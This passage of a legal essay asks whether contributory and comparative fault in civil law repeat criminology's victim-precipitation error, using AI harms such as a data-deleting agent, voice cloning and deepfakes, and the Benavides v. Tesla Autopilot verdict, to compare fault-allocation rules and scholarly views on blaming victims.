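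The workplace count exaggerates the trend, since it includes passing mentions and Google Scholar itself was growing. The Dallas studies also show that criminology has not completely abandoned the idea. But the trend is real enough to worry Cortina and colleagues, who say that researchers end up blaming victims even when they do not mean to.

They propose "perpetrator predation" instead. On this view a victim's traits can matter, but only because the perpetrator makes them matter. If a manager bullies a shy clerk, the clerk's shyness helps explain the manager's choice, but the clerk isn't responsible for that choice. Someone who studies precipitation could reply that this concedes most of the facts and changes only the name, but the name makes a practical difference. A company that thinks the clerk invites bullying will send the clerk on an assertiveness course, while one that thinks the manager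 preys on shy people will deal with the manager.

Wolfgang's cases don't fit the new name. It would be odd to call the wife with the butcher knife a predator who chose as her victim a husband with a habit of attacking her. When the person who is hurt started the violence, a theory that covers only the other party leaves out something important.

### Victims who apply for compensation

The idea also survives in American victim compensation. Every state runs a programme, partly funded under the federal Victims of Crime Act of 1984, that helps victims of violent crime with costs such as medical bills, lost wages and funerals. Many of these programmes can reduce or refuse payment because of "contributory conduct", meaning that the victim's own behaviour helped cause the injury. If the victim has died, the family can be refused help with funeral costs for the same reason.

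Some version of the rule is easy to defend, since few taxpayers would want to pay the medical bills of an armed robber whose target shot him. But officials usually decide these claims from paperwork, much of it supplied by the police, sometimes before anybody knows what happened. They can deny a claim on the suspicion that the victim was in a gang or buying drugs, without a charge or a trial. Wolfgang's evidence had the same weakness, but he used it only to compile statistics, not to decide claims.

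In a 2023 investigation, the Associated Press obtained racial data from 23 states and found that 19 refused Black applicants disproportionately often. Some, including Indiana, Georgia and South Dakota, were nearly twice as likely to refuse Black applicants as white applicants. These figures cover refusals for every reason, including missed deadlines and missing documents, so they do not measure the effect of conduct rules alone. But conduct rules leave more to an official's judgement than deadlines do, which creates more room for bias.

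Some governments have begun to restrict when victim compensation programmes can count a victim's conduct against a claim. Since 2022 Pennsylvania has barred its programme from refusing help with funerals or counselling because of how a homicide victim behaved. In 2024 the US Justice Department proposed federal rules that would narrow the states' use of contributory conduct. The Pennsylvania reform is a sensible compromise, because a mother who needs to bury her son did not contribute to his death, even if he did.

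### The errors

Victim precipitation went wrong in at least six separate ways, and another rule that counts victims' conduct might repeat some of them without the rest:

1. It treated a cause as a fault. The crime could not have happened without the victim's conduct, so the conduct counted against the victim.
2. It judged conduct by the result, and condemned things that people do every day without harm.
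3. It put lawful choices, personal weaknesses and reputation in the same category as wrongful acts.
4. It relied on the offender's version of events, or on officials who had heard little else.
5. It treated blame as a fixed quantity, so that any fault in the victim made the offender less guilty.
6. It looked only at the victim and the offender, and ignored others who could have prevented the harm more easily.

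## How does civil law count a victim's own fault?

Civil courts were rejecting claims because of the claimant's own carelessness more than a century before von Hentig wrote about born victims. The term "contributory fault" covers the rules they applied and the milder ones that followed. The defendant normally has to prove that the claimant took too little care and that this helped cause the loss, so a bad reputation is not enough. If the defendant proves both, the effect on compensation depends heavily on where the claimant sues.

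The deleted-data case, in which the electronics shop lost $100,000, shows how the rules differ. Suppose a jury puts 20% of the fault on the shop for ignoring the advice about backups, 30% on the AI company that deployed the agent, and 50% on the restaurant owner who used it. These percentages are invented, not taken from the mock jurors' answers. Suppose also that the restaurant has since failed and its owner has no money. Depending on the rule, the shop collects anything from nothing to $80,000.

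### From a pole in the road to percentages

The rule that a victim's own fault bars any recovery goes back to *Butterfield v Forrester*, an English case of 1809. Forrester was repairing his house and had put a pole across part of the public road. Butterfield left a pub one August evening, rode off fast and hit the pole, though there was still enough light to see it from a hundred yards away. Lord Ellenborough held that one person's fault does not excuse another from taking ordinary care of himself. Butterfield got nothing, although Forrester should not have blocked the road.

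Under this rule, called contributory negligence, a victim who is even slightly at fault gets no compensation. The electronics shop was 20% at fault, so the two parties who share the other 80% owe it nothing. The same would be true if the shop were only 1% at fault. Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and Washington, DC still apply the rule to most negligence claims.

Judges soon found it too harsh to reject every claim by a victim who was partly at fault. In *Davies v Mann* (1842), Davies had tied his donkey's front feet together and left it to graze on a public road. Mann's wagon came downhill at "a smartish pace" and killed it. Davies won because the wagon driver could have avoided the donkey by taking ordinary care, even if Davies was wrong to leave it there. Otherwise, one judge pointed out, a driver could run over a man asleep in the road and escape liability.

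This became the doctrine of last clear chance, under which a careless victim still recovers everything if the defendant had the final opportunity to avoid the harm. The whole claim can therefore depend on who acted last, which makes the doctrine awkward to apply to an AI agent. The shop had been careless for some time before the agent deleted the files, which suggests that somebody else had the last chance, but no human was watching during the deletion.

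In *British Columbia Electric Railway v Loach*, a 1916 appeal from Canada to the Privy Council, a man rode onto a level crossing without looking. The driver of the oncoming railway car saw him but could not stop because the brakes were defective. The Privy Council held the railway liable because, by sending the car out in that state, it had deprived itself of its last chance to avoid the collision. An AI company that releases an agent with no step for confirming deletions seems to be in a somewhat similar position.

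In the Law Reform (Contributory Negligence) Act 1945, Parliament abandoned the all-or-nothing approach to a victim's own fault. Judges in Britain now reduce damages by the amount they consider just and equitable, given the claimant's share in the responsibility for the damage. They consider how much the claimant's carelessness contributed to the damage and how blameworthy it was.

The Act refers to responsibility for the *damage*, which is wider than responsibility for the accident. In *Froom v Butcher* (1976), a driver who wasn't wearing a seat belt lost 20% of his damages because a belt would have prevented most of his injuries, even though the collision was entirely the other driver's fault. Similarly, the lack of a backup turned a minor problem into a $100,000 loss, even though it did not cause the agent to delete anything.

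California's Supreme Court made the change itself in *Li v. Yellow Cab Co.* (1975). Nga Li turned across three lanes of oncoming traffic to reach a petrol station, and a speeding taxi that had gone through a yellow light hit her car. The trial judge found both drivers negligent, so she got nothing. The Supreme Court replaced the bar with comparative negligence, which reduces the claim by the victim's percentage of fault. It also dropped last clear chance as a separate doctrine, because courts that can divide the loss don't need an exception to the bar.

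### How much fault is too much?

In *Li*, the court adopted pure comparative negligence, which lets victims recover part of their loss unless they were 100% at fault. If all the defendants can pay, a shop that lost $100,000 collects $80,000 if it was 20% at fault and $10,000 if it was 90% at fault. Most American states bar recovery by a victim who was 90% at fault. Under a 50% bar, a victim with 50% or more of the fault gets nothing. Under a 51% bar, a victim with exactly 50% of the fault still collects half of the loss, but a victim with more than 50% gets nothing.

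| Victim's fault | Pure | 50% bar | 51% bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $80,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| 49% | $51,000 | $51,000 | $51,000 |
| 50% | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| 51% | $49,000 | $0 | $0 |

The gap between the two bars matters because an even split is an obvious verdict for a jury that can't choose between two careless people. The California court rejected such thresholds because they only move the lottery to a different place. Nguyen and colleagues call the sudden drops in recovery "cliffs", and the old complete bar has one too, just above zero fault.

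Juries may avoid assigning a victim so much fault that the victim gets nothing. A study by Best and Donohue, which Nguyen and colleagues cite, found that juries in places with a 51% bar were less likely to put a victim's fault above 50% than juries in places with the pure rule. But the study compared real verdicts from different places, so it can't show that the bar changed jurors' decisions. Victims who expect to be found more than 50% at fault may not sue where the bar would leave them with nothing.

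States also differ on whose fault to compare with the victim's. Most add the defendants' shares together, but Wisconsin and Minnesota generally compare the victim with each defendant separately. Say a jury assigns 30% of the fault to the shop, 25% to the model's developer, 25% to the deployer and 20% to the user. The defendants' shares total 70%, so in most states the shop could collect $70,000. In Wisconsin it could well collect nothing, because its share is larger than any one defendant's. This difference could matter a good deal for AI, because the more companies the supply chain has, the more easily the victim can end up with the largest single share.

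### When one party can't pay

Fault percentages determine how much the victim should collect, but not from whom. The electronics shop was 20% at fault, so it is entitled to $80,000 under any version of comparative negligence. The restaurant owner's share of that is $50,000, which he doesn't have.

Under several liability, also called proportionate liability, each defendant pays only its own percentage. The AI company pays $30,000, and the shop is left with a claim for the other $50,000 against the restaurant owner, who cannot pay. Under joint and several liability, the shop can demand the full $80,000 from the AI company. The company can then seek the owner's $50,000 from him, a right known as contribution, but he cannot pay the company either. The shop's share of the fault is the same under both rules, which differ only in who bears the risk that a wrongdoer cannot pay.

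English law generally keeps joint and several liability where two or more wrongdoers cause one indivisible injury. Many American states have limited it since the 1980s, partly because of cases like *Walt Disney World Co. v. Wood* (1987). A woman was hurt on a Disney driving attraction when her fiancé rammed her vehicle from behind. The jury put 14% of the fault on her, 85% on the fiancé and 1% on Disney, and the Supreme Court of Florida upheld a judgment that made Disney pay 86% of her damages.

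Some states compromise by reserving joint and several liability for defendants with most of the fault. A 51% threshold would not help the shop, because the AI company has only 30% of the fault and so pays $30,000, the same as under several liability. The rule makes a defendant with money cover another's share only if that defendant bears most of the fault, and in cases involving AI systems, most of the fault may often lie with a user who has very little money.

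Another compromise, used in the Uniform Comparative Fault Act, is to divide the uncollectable share among everyone else at fault, including the victim, in proportion to their percentages. The Act is a model law that American drafters proposed in 1977. Because the shop is 20% at fault and the AI company 30%, the shop absorbs $20,000 of the restaurant owner's $50,000 and the company pays the other $30,000. The company then pays $60,000 in all, the same amount it would have paid if the jury had ignored the restaurant owner and divided the whole loss 40% to 60% between the shop and the company.

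| Rule | The shop collects | The shop is left to bear |
|---|---|---|
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $100,000 |
| Comparative negligence, several liability | $30,000 | $70,000 |
| Comparative negligence, joint and several liability above a 51% threshold | $30,000 | $70,000 |
| Comparative negligence, missing share reallocated | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| Comparative negligence, joint and several liability | $80,000 | $20,000 |

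A victim who was not at fault would bear none of a reallocated share and would collect the full $100,000 from the AI company, as under joint and several liability. Under several liability, the same victim would collect only $30,000. A non-user can therefore lose far more from several liability than from being found careless.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. The crash killed her and badly injured him.

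Tesla was both developer and deployer, McGee was the user, and the couple were clearly non-users. McGee had already settled with the claimants, as Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) explains, so Tesla was the only defendant at trial. Nobody disputed that McGee had been distracted. The claimants argued that Tesla shared responsibility because Autopilot worked on roads it was not designed for and did too little to make sure drivers were paying attention. They also argued that its name and marketing encouraged people to trust it too much.

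On 1 August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla, which left none for the couple. In a filing to investors, Tesla (2026) reports compensatory damages of $129 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the company rather than compensate anyone.

Several liability then reduced the compensation. According to CarPro's *Tesla hit with 243 million verdict in fatal autopilot crash trial*, the jury valued the losses at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) puts Tesla's 33% share at $19.5 million and $23.1 million. Florida abolished joint and several liability for most such claims in 2006, and its courts let juries assign a share of fault to someone who is not on trial. The remaining $86.4 million was therefore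 McGee's share, and the claimants had already settled with him. Under joint and several liability, Tesla could have owed the full $129 million, less some credit for the settlement.

A defendant in Tesla's position has a strong reason to blame an absent party, a tactic American lawyers call the empty-chair defence. Each percentage point of fault that the jury moved from Tesla to McGee saved the company $1.29 million, and McGee had no financial reason to argue back. The same defence would help any AI company whose user has settled, gone bankrupt or disappeared.

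Marquette University Law School notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the Tesla's own driver, and that a driver with McGee's share of the fault would collect nothing in most states. His 67% share exceeds the limit under either bar. A bystander's claim against the maker does not shrink to zero just because the user was mostly at fault, which is probably the main advantage current law gives non-users over users.

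The 33% must mean something looser than carelessness, such as a share of responsibility for the crash. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business law centre that supports Tesla's appeal, points out that the claimants took the case to trial only on strict liability, which does not require carelessness. Florida law nevertheless has juries divide "fault" in product cases.

The trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused in February 2026 to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed in March to the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. Public reports show no ruling yet. The most basic objection to the verdict is that Tesla should not be liable at all. In *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), four business groups argue that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the safety features, and that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented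 the crash. They add that automatic braking for objects outside the lane would make cars stop for hazards that aren't there and get hit from behind. They also say that liability on this scale punishes a company for offering one safety feature without several more.

The point about braking is fair, but it does little to answer the complaint that drivers could switch Autopilot on in unsuitable places, because restricting where the system works doesn't make a car brake for obstacles that aren't there. The groups reply that such restrictions were not standard in 2019 and that ordinary buyers would not have expected them. Florida does allow a jury to judge a design by what an ordinary consumer would expect, but that is an odd test for a bystander, who is not the consumer and may never have heard of Autopilot. Under Florida's alternative test, the jury considers whether a reasonable change of design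 would have reduced the foreseeable risk of harm. That test suits bystanders better, since hitting people in its path is an obvious risk of a car.

The other dispute is about punitive damages. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to limit the award to three times the *net* compensatory damages if it doesn't throw out the judgment. Three times Tesla's $42.6 million share is about $128 million. Three times the full $129 million would be $387 million, well above the $200 million awarded. If the states are right about how to measure the limit, McGee's 67% share of the fault reduces both the compensatory and the punitive damages Tesla owes. The Washington Legal Foundation goes further and argues that where a third party bears most of the fault, there should be no punitive damages, or at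 most an amount equal to the compensation.

Electrek, which is openly critical of Tesla's position, also reports that Judge Bloom sanctioned the company in October 2025 for "willful" violations. An independent researcher had recovered crash data that Tesla had told the claimants did not exist. If no one recovers such data, a jury may see the driver's obvious mistake but not the company's records when it divides fault between them.

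### Bystanders and product claims

Bystanders could not always bring such a case. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, describes how nineteenth-century courts mostly limited claims over defective products to people who had a contract with the seller, so a car dealer could sue the manufacturer but a pedestrian could not. *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916) removed this requirement for negligence claims in New York. *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969) did the same for strict liability claims in California, when Justice Peters allowed people in an oncoming car to sue the maker of the car that hit them.

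The bystander's own carelessness still counts in these claims. Under the condition New York set in *Codling v Paglia*, carelessness ended the claim entirely. California extended comparative fault to strict product liability in *Daly v. General Motors* (1978), so a careless claimant's award there is reduced by their percentage of the fault.

Bystanders cannot bring every kind of product claim either. Before the Tesla trial, the judge dismissed a claim that the company had negligently misrepresented what Autopilot could do. WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, an account by a law firm that defends companies, explains that such a claim depends on a duty to the person who relied on the statement, and Tesla had no such duty to these claimants. Tesla's advertising may have given McGee false confidence, but the couple who were harmed while standing beside the Tahoe had not read it.

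An AI system also has to count as a product, and American courts have traditionally separated products from services and often asked whether the thing is tangible. Sharkey would instead have courts ask whether a technology exposes society to grave and widespread harm. She cites *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries*, in which the US Supreme Court held that the maker of a turbine could be liable for failing to warn of asbestos parts that others added later. By analogy, a developer may still be liable if a deployer or user changed the system before it hurt somebody. But product claims mostly concern physical injury and property damage, so the deleted data is a harder case than the crash.

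### Where the victim's carelessness doesn't count

Traditionally, a person who harms somebody on purpose cannot use the victim's carelessness as a defence. The House of Lords applied this principle to fraud in *Standard Chartered Bank v Pakistan National Shipping Corporation* (2002), holding that the 1945 Act does not let a fraudster reduce the damages because the victim was also at fault. If the police caught the man who faked the influencer's kidnapping, he could hardly demand a reduction because her husband hadn't phoned her.

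The traditional rule protects the couple best against him, but he is the one party nobody can find. They would sue the fan who made the recordings and the AI company behind the tool for negligence or under product liability, and the rule does not stop either of those defendants from raising the husband's failure to call.

The scammer's absence can hurt victims in another way. If a jury may assign him a share of the fault, that share could easily be the largest, and under several liability nobody pays it. In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), where an unknown gunman had shot a customer in a Walmart car park, the Supreme Court of Florida held that the store could not reduce its own share by adding the gunman to the verdict form, because its negligence was the failure to protect customers from people like him. Other states let juries compare careless defendants with deliberate criminals,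 so victims of the same scam could recover very different amounts in different states.

Courts also make allowances for panic. In *Jones v Boyce* (1816), a passenger jumped from a runaway coach and broke his leg. The coach never overturned, so he would have been safer in his seat. Lord Ellenborough told the jury to ask whether jumping was a reasonable response to the danger as it appeared at that moment, and the passenger won. The influencer's husband could ask for the same allowance, although a jury might think that making a phone call takes less composure than staying on a runaway coach.

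Property owners have a further protection. In *LeRoy Fibre Co. v. Chicago, Milwaukee & St. Paul Railway* (1914), a company had stacked flax straw on its own land beside a railway line, and sparks from a passing engine set it alight. The railway argued that the company was careless to keep anything so flammable there. The US Supreme Court disagreed, holding that owners may use their land on the assumption that their neighbours will obey the law, and do not have to arrange it so that their neighbours' negligence will do no damage.

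Justice Holmes agreed only in part, because he thought distance should matter. If the stacks stood so close to the track that even a well-run train was likely to set them on fire, the owner had taken that risk and should not be able to shift the loss to the railway merely because this train was badly run.

*LeRoy* is about land, and a court could decline to extend it to voices or data. If a court did extend it, Holmes's distinction would separate the influencer from the owner of the electronics shop. Posting videos of oneself is dangerous only because other people may misuse them. But disks often fail without anybody's negligence, so a shop that depends on its order records needs a backup even if nobody else on the server does anything wrong.

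## Does contributory fault repeat the error of victim precipitation?

A jury that assigns 20% of the fault to the electronics shop is doing something close to what Amir did with his police files. It takes a harm that someone else began, finds something the victim did or failed to do, and counts it against the victim. If victim precipitation was a mistake, courts may have been making the same one since Butterfield v. Forrester in 1809.

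Contributory fault and victim precipitation both start from how the victim contributed to the harm, such as the missing backup or the videos on TikTok. Both then need a view of how sensible people behave, and people disagree about that. The *Opening Brief of Respondent Cross Appellant* in a Washington State appeal concerns Ms Gorman, who left a sliding door open at night for fresh air and her pets. Dogs got in and attacked her, and the trial judge let the jury consider whether she was partly at fault. Some people sleep with a door open all summer and others never would, so her damages could depend on which of them sat on the jury.

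The percentages of fault also have to add up to 100, so every point a jury assigns to the victim reduces someone else's share, much as blaming the victim reduced the offender's blame in Amir's account of rape. This gives defendants a financial reason to investigate the victim. A company sued over a fake nude, for example, has reason to read through the woman's old posts.

Defenders of comparative negligence have a good answer to most of this. A victim's award is not reduced for contributing to the harm without carelessness, as in the example of the pensioner and the identity thief. Courts judge carelessness by the public standard of the reasonable person. Most of von Hentig's thirteen types would meet that standard, since being old, lonely or foreign is not a failure to take care. The court is dividing a loss and need not condemn anybody. Somebody has to bear the $100,000, and making the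 defendant bear all of it is as much a choice as making the victim do so. Most of these cases are also accidents, so there is no criminal for a reduced award to excuse.

The civil rule also differs in that it divides a financial loss, which is a fixed quantity, and this is probably the best point in its favour. Whatever part of a $100,000 loss the shop doesn't bear, somebody else must. Blame isn't fixed in this way. Two men who rob a bank together don't get half a sentence each, so Amir had no right to infer from a woman's contribution that her rapist was less guilty. But the fact that somebody must bear the loss doesn't explain why the victim should pay any of it.

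### Is carelessness about oneself a fault?

Schwartz (1978), in *Contributory and Comparative Negligence*, argued that a careless claimant is mostly not at fault in the way a careless defendant is, and that the two look alike only because the law calls both negligent. If someone won't spend $60 to remove a $100 risk to other people, he is putting his own interests ahead of theirs, which is antisocial. If the risk falls only on himself, he has wronged nobody and is "merely foolish".

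Schwartz still thought that the law should reduce the claimant's damages. The claimant's foolishness concerned nobody else at the time, but if the claimant sues, the defendant has to pay for a loss that ordinary prudence would have prevented. Schwartz thought it would be "basically unfair" to ignore that completely, though he admitted that this was a common-sense judgement he could not derive from any general principle of fairness. It justifies dividing the loss but not the old rule that barred the claim completely, which would let the defendant escape liability for worse conduct because the victim had been foolish.

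This is a rather weak foundation. Anyone could also say that the loss would never have happened without the influencer's videos. Under Schwartz's argument, her only protection is that posting them wasn't foolish, and a juror who dislikes TikTok might disagree.

Simons (1995), in *Philosophical Foundations of Tort Law*, pointed out that selfishness cannot be the whole difference between carelessness towards others and carelessness towards oneself. A drunk woman driving home on a nearly empty road at night mainly endangers herself. If she hits a pedestrian, she has treated his life no more lightly than her own, but she is still at fault. But Simons found it much harder to justify criticising people for how they rank their own interests. Someone who risks his own safety usually has a reason, and a court should be slow to call the choice unreasonable.

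Twenty years later, Simons (2016), in *Victim Fault and Victim Strict Responsibility in Anglo-American Tort Law*, showed how a court could put this into numbers. A daydreaming driver hits a daydreaming pedestrian. Staying alert would have been a burden of 50 for each of them and would have avoided an expected harm of 200 to the pedestrian. Under a plain cost-benefit test they are equally careless, so the driver pays half the damages. Simons suggests doubling the pedestrian's burden to 100 because she endangered only herself. The expected harm is then four times the driver's burden but only twice hers, so the driver's share rises to two-thirds. If the burden had been 110 for each of them, doubling hers to 220 would put it above the expected harm, and only the driver would be negligent.

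The factor of two is arbitrary, but so is the factor of one that a jury uses when it compares the two kinds of carelessness as if they were the same.

Courts already relax the standard for some victims. In many American states, a rescuer is at fault only if the rescue was rash or reckless. An English judge considered a woman's phobia of being trapped in a car when deciding whether she was careless not to wear a seat belt. A judge would be unlikely to do the same for a driver who had injured someone else. Schwartz noted that pedestrians who sue careless motorists typically lose only a small part of their damages.

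Simons also observes that in many cases where a court reduces damages, it isn't obvious that the victim should have acted differently, which causes more trouble for the defenders. Suppose a careless driver hits a Jehovah's Witness, who refuses a blood transfusion on religious grounds and dies. The victim was entitled to refuse, but a court might still decide that the driver should not pay for a death that the transfusion would have prevented. Simons calls this "strict responsibility", meaning that the victim bears the loss resulting from a choice that nobody criticises.

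Strict responsibility sounds kinder than calling people negligent, and it avoids the condemnation that made victim precipitation so offensive. But it also gives up the requirement of fault, which was the main difference between the civil rule and the criminologists' theory. An AI company could tell the influencer that she was free to post her videos, but that its shareholders should not have to subsidise her hobby. Simons does not want a rule that broad, and he accepts that some choices should never reduce a victim's damages. His examples mostly involve someone who declines a specific protection, such as a seat belt, rather than someone who goes about in public.

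### Rape victims in civil courts

Most civil cases concern accidents, but the ones that most resemble Amir's do not. Victims of violent crime often sue a landlord, hotel or employer for failing to protect them, because the criminal is usually in prison or penniless. These defendants can argue in their defense that the victim was careless.

In *Morris v. Yogi Bear's Jellystone Park Camp Resort* (Louisiana, 1989), a 13-year-old girl had gone off with a group of boys to drink beer. They raped her, and she was found 12% at fault in relation to them. In *Beul v. ASSE International* (2000), a jury put 41% of the fault on a 16-year-old German exchange student whose American host father had repeatedly raped her. In *Ozaki v. Association of Apartment Owners* (1998), a security guard in Hawaii let an agitated man into a block of flats without warning his former girlfriend, and he killed her. The jury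 gave the killer 92% of the fault, the block's owners 3% and the dead woman 5%, because she had sworn at him and tried to get into her flat. Because her share was larger than the owners', they did not have to pay theirs.

These verdicts clearly did more than divide damages. They also show how little the reasonable-person standard protects a plaintiff when a jury decides how a reasonable girl would behave around beer. Nourse (2024) still lists comparative fault among the common-law defences to civil claims.

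In *Citizen No-Duty Rules* (1999), the American tort scholar Ellen Bublick examined how widely courts accepted such defences and recommended limits on them. Her basic idea, which Simons adopts, is that people have no duty to restrict their lives to avoid becoming victims of crime. If a woman walks through a dangerous part of the city, for example, a court should not ask the jury whether that was wise. A fixed rule is needed because freedom of movement is worth little if a jury can later reduce her damages for using it.

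On this view, the rule must also apply when the victim sues a careless landlord or hotel. Otherwise the hotel could still use her carelessness as a defense, even though the rapist could not. Since the hotel is the one with money, she would lose most of what the rule was meant to protect.

A hotel could fairly object to paying full damages when a guest left her door wide open, since closing it would have taken almost no effort. Under the no-duty rule, some careless people will receive full damages, but many others will be spared an inquiry into their drinking and clothes. That trade-off seems worthwhile for rape. It is much harder to justify for a burgled warehouse, because a company has no comparable privacy or freedom to lose.

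In a later article, *Comparative Fault to the Limits*, Bublick (2003) examined the many other cases in which judges refuse to let a defendant plead the victim's fault. She argued that these refusals follow consistent principles, some concerning victims who lack the capacity to protect themselves and others concerning fundamental values or a person's autonomy. Courts have already noticed that ordinary comparative negligence gives bad answers in some cases, though mostly one kind of case at a time.

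### Risk in one direction

In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), the legal theorist George Fletcher argued instead that who should pay depends on how much risk the two parties impose on each other and whether the defendant has an excuse. Two motorists expose each other to roughly the same danger, but a pilot flying over a house endangers people inside who pose no such danger to him. If the plane crashes on them, the pilot should pay even if he flew carefully.

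Non-users of AI are mostly in the position of the people in the house. Anyone with the cloning tool could impersonate the influencer, and she did nothing to put the company or its customers at risk. Fletcher's principle therefore gives her a strong claim even before anyone asks who was careless.

Simons found only a brief passage on careless victims in Fletcher's account. In it, Fletcher allowed that a victim who imposes excessive risks on others may lose the claim, because the risk no longer runs in one direction. He conceded that this could not explain why a victim who endangers only himself should lose anything. He later told Schwartz that he no longer supported even the defence against victims who endanger others. Applied strictly, his principle would therefore give the electronics shop its full $100,000, whether or not it had a backup.

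Many people will find that result too generous, and Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, rejects the principle behind it. Slavny finds no compelling moral reason to care about reciprocity as such, and thinks two other considerations override it: how far each side could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the risky activity. The shop could have copied its files, which counts against it, but nearly every non-user has a stronger claim because the gains from the AI system went to somebody else.

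### Coase and the reciprocal harm

By contrast, the economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that harm runs both ways. He objected that when A harms B, people ask only how to restrain A. One of his examples was a Victorian confectioner whose machinery disturbed a doctor next door. The noise was a nuisance only because the doctor had built a consulting room against the shared wall, and stopping the machines would protect the doctor by harming the confectioner. Coase thought the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm.

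Coase argued that if the two neighbours could bargain easily, they would reach the cheaper solution whoever had the legal right. The doctor might pay for quieter machines, or the confectioner might pay the doctor to move his consulting room. The legal rule would determine who paid whom. When bargaining is difficult, the rule can also determine what happens. Non-users cannot bargain at all; the influencer, for instance, has no way to negotiate with every stranger who might want to use her voice.

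This resembles victim precipitation because Coase would agree with Schafer that the victim is always a cause of the harm, but he draws nearly the opposite conclusion. Since both sides are always causes, a court cannot decide who should pay merely by showing that the victim was a cause. Anyone who accepts Coase's argument must reject Schafer's inference from cause to responsibility.

The usual objection to Coase is that he ignores rights. A mugging is also reciprocal in his sense, because protecting the victim's wallet harms the mugger, and no sane court would weigh the two harms against each other. A court that compared the burdens of prevention would probably reach the right answer about sexual deepfakes, because it is much easier for one company to block them than for millions of women to take down their photographs. But if blocking became difficult and deleting photographs became easy,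 the same comparison could make the women responsible for leaving their photographs online.

An economist might answer that the calculation should include how much women value being able to appear in public. That helps, but to be consistent, it would also have to include how much the man enjoys his fakes. Most people would say that his enjoyment counts for nothing, but in saying so they rely on a right. Coase's approach works better where neither side has an obvious right to prevail, as with the confectioner and the doctor, or perhaps two businesses that share a server.

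### Should the criminal get a lighter sentence?

Everything so far concerns who pays. A few legal scholars would also let the victim's conduct reduce the punishment, which returns the argument to criminal blame, as the victimologists framed it.

Harel (1994), in *Efficiency and Fairness in Criminal Law*, proposed lighter punishment, or none, for some crimes against careless victims. He argued that people would take more precautions if the law protected them less when they were careless. He also argued that lighter penalties would be fairer, because careless people use more than their share of the public money spent on protection, and the lighter penalties would offset that excess.

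The extra incentive for victims to take care looks weak. Schwartz calculated what a victim can expect from a civil claim with no deduction for carelessness. Suppose the risk is $100 and there is a 60% chance that there will be a defendant to hold liable. Damages cover 80% of the loss, and the lawyer keeps a third of them. The claim's expected value is then $32 (100 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 2/3). The victim bears the other $68, and so already has a good incentive to take any precaution that costs less than that. If the prospect of losing some compensation adds little to that incentive, the prospect that a burglar will serve eight months instead of twelve must add almost nothing.

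Schwartz also cited the history of workplace injuries. When American states introduced workers' compensation, an employee's carelessness stopped affecting the claim, and the accident rate fell sharply in the following years. There was no surge in carelessness, but this doesn't prove that liability rules have no effect on workers, because employers also had new reasons to make their factories safer.

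Harel's proposal has a worse side effect, which is that it would steer criminals toward the victims the law protects less. If the sentence for faking nudes of a woman were lower when her account was public, a man who wanted to make them would have a reason to choose women with public accounts. The argument from fairness is also flawed, because it assumes that careless people use more than their share of police protection, when it is the criminal who takes up police time.

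In *Conditional Rights and Comparative Wrongs* (2005), Vera Bergelson offers a more careful version, arguing that people's rights depend partly on their own actions. On her account, victims can voluntarily reduce their right not to be harmed, by consenting or accepting a risk, or reduce it involuntarily, by attacking one of the offender's rights. The offender should then have a complete or partial defence, which would bring consent, self-defence and provocation under one principle.

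Bergelson's test sorts the old cases surprisingly well, in effect keeping what was sound in Wolfgang's definition and rejecting Amir's. The husband who attacked his wife with a piece of concrete had violated her rights before she stabbed him, so his conduct counts, whereas a woman who accepts a drink has violated nobody's rights. Bergelson told the ABA Journal's *Law Prof* that wearing a low-cut red dress, having a drink with a man or kissing him does not reduce a woman's right not to be harmed, and that the law may not require people to "assume the risk" of intentional wrongdoing. She thinks someone who persuades a drunken friend to drive him home is different because he did accept the risk of a crash.

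Bergelson's case is weaker where she argues from desert. She holds that offenders should be punished only for the harm they caused, not for the victim's part in it. This assumes that responsibility comes in a fixed amount, and the example of the bank robbers shows why it doesn't. Critics can also say that the criminal law already recognises self-defence and, to some extent, provocation, and that judges can take the rest into account at sentencing. A general defence would give every defendant a reason to blame the victim in court, including defendants whose claims Bergelson would reject. Gruber (2003), who wanted a similar defence, objected in *Victim Wrongs* to the widespread agreement that nobody should ever blame a victim. She has a point about the concrete block, but it doesn't follow that the law needs a new defence to deal with it.

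### Three non-users

Suppose a man copies a woman's holiday photographs from her public Instagram account, puts them through an AI image tool and posts fake nudes of her. She sues him and the company that runs the tool. He acted on purpose, so he cannot defend himself by arguing that she should have made her account private. The company is in the same position as the hotel. It would argue that she could have avoided the harm by changing one setting, and if she was wearing a bikini in the photographs, its lawyers might raise that too.

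Here the analogy with victim precipitation holds almost completely. She did something lawful that countless people do every day without harm, and it looks imprudent only because of what a stranger did with it. Her choice endangered nobody else. The only sure way to avoid the risk is to keep one's face out of public view, which is a lot to ask of a teacher, a politician, or anyone whose friends take pictures. Fletcher and Bublick would both give her full damages, though for different reasons, and even Bergelson would not reduce the man's liability. Her share of the fault should be zero, and a judge should not let a jury consider assigning her any.

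The case is different when a car running on an AI driving system hits a pedestrian who stepped into the road away from any crossing. No one preyed on her, and she may well have been careless. But her carelessness should be judged by whether she looked, not by where she crossed. Many American states have a general offence of jaywalking and Britain does not, but that legal difference doesn't make crossing a quiet road any more careless.

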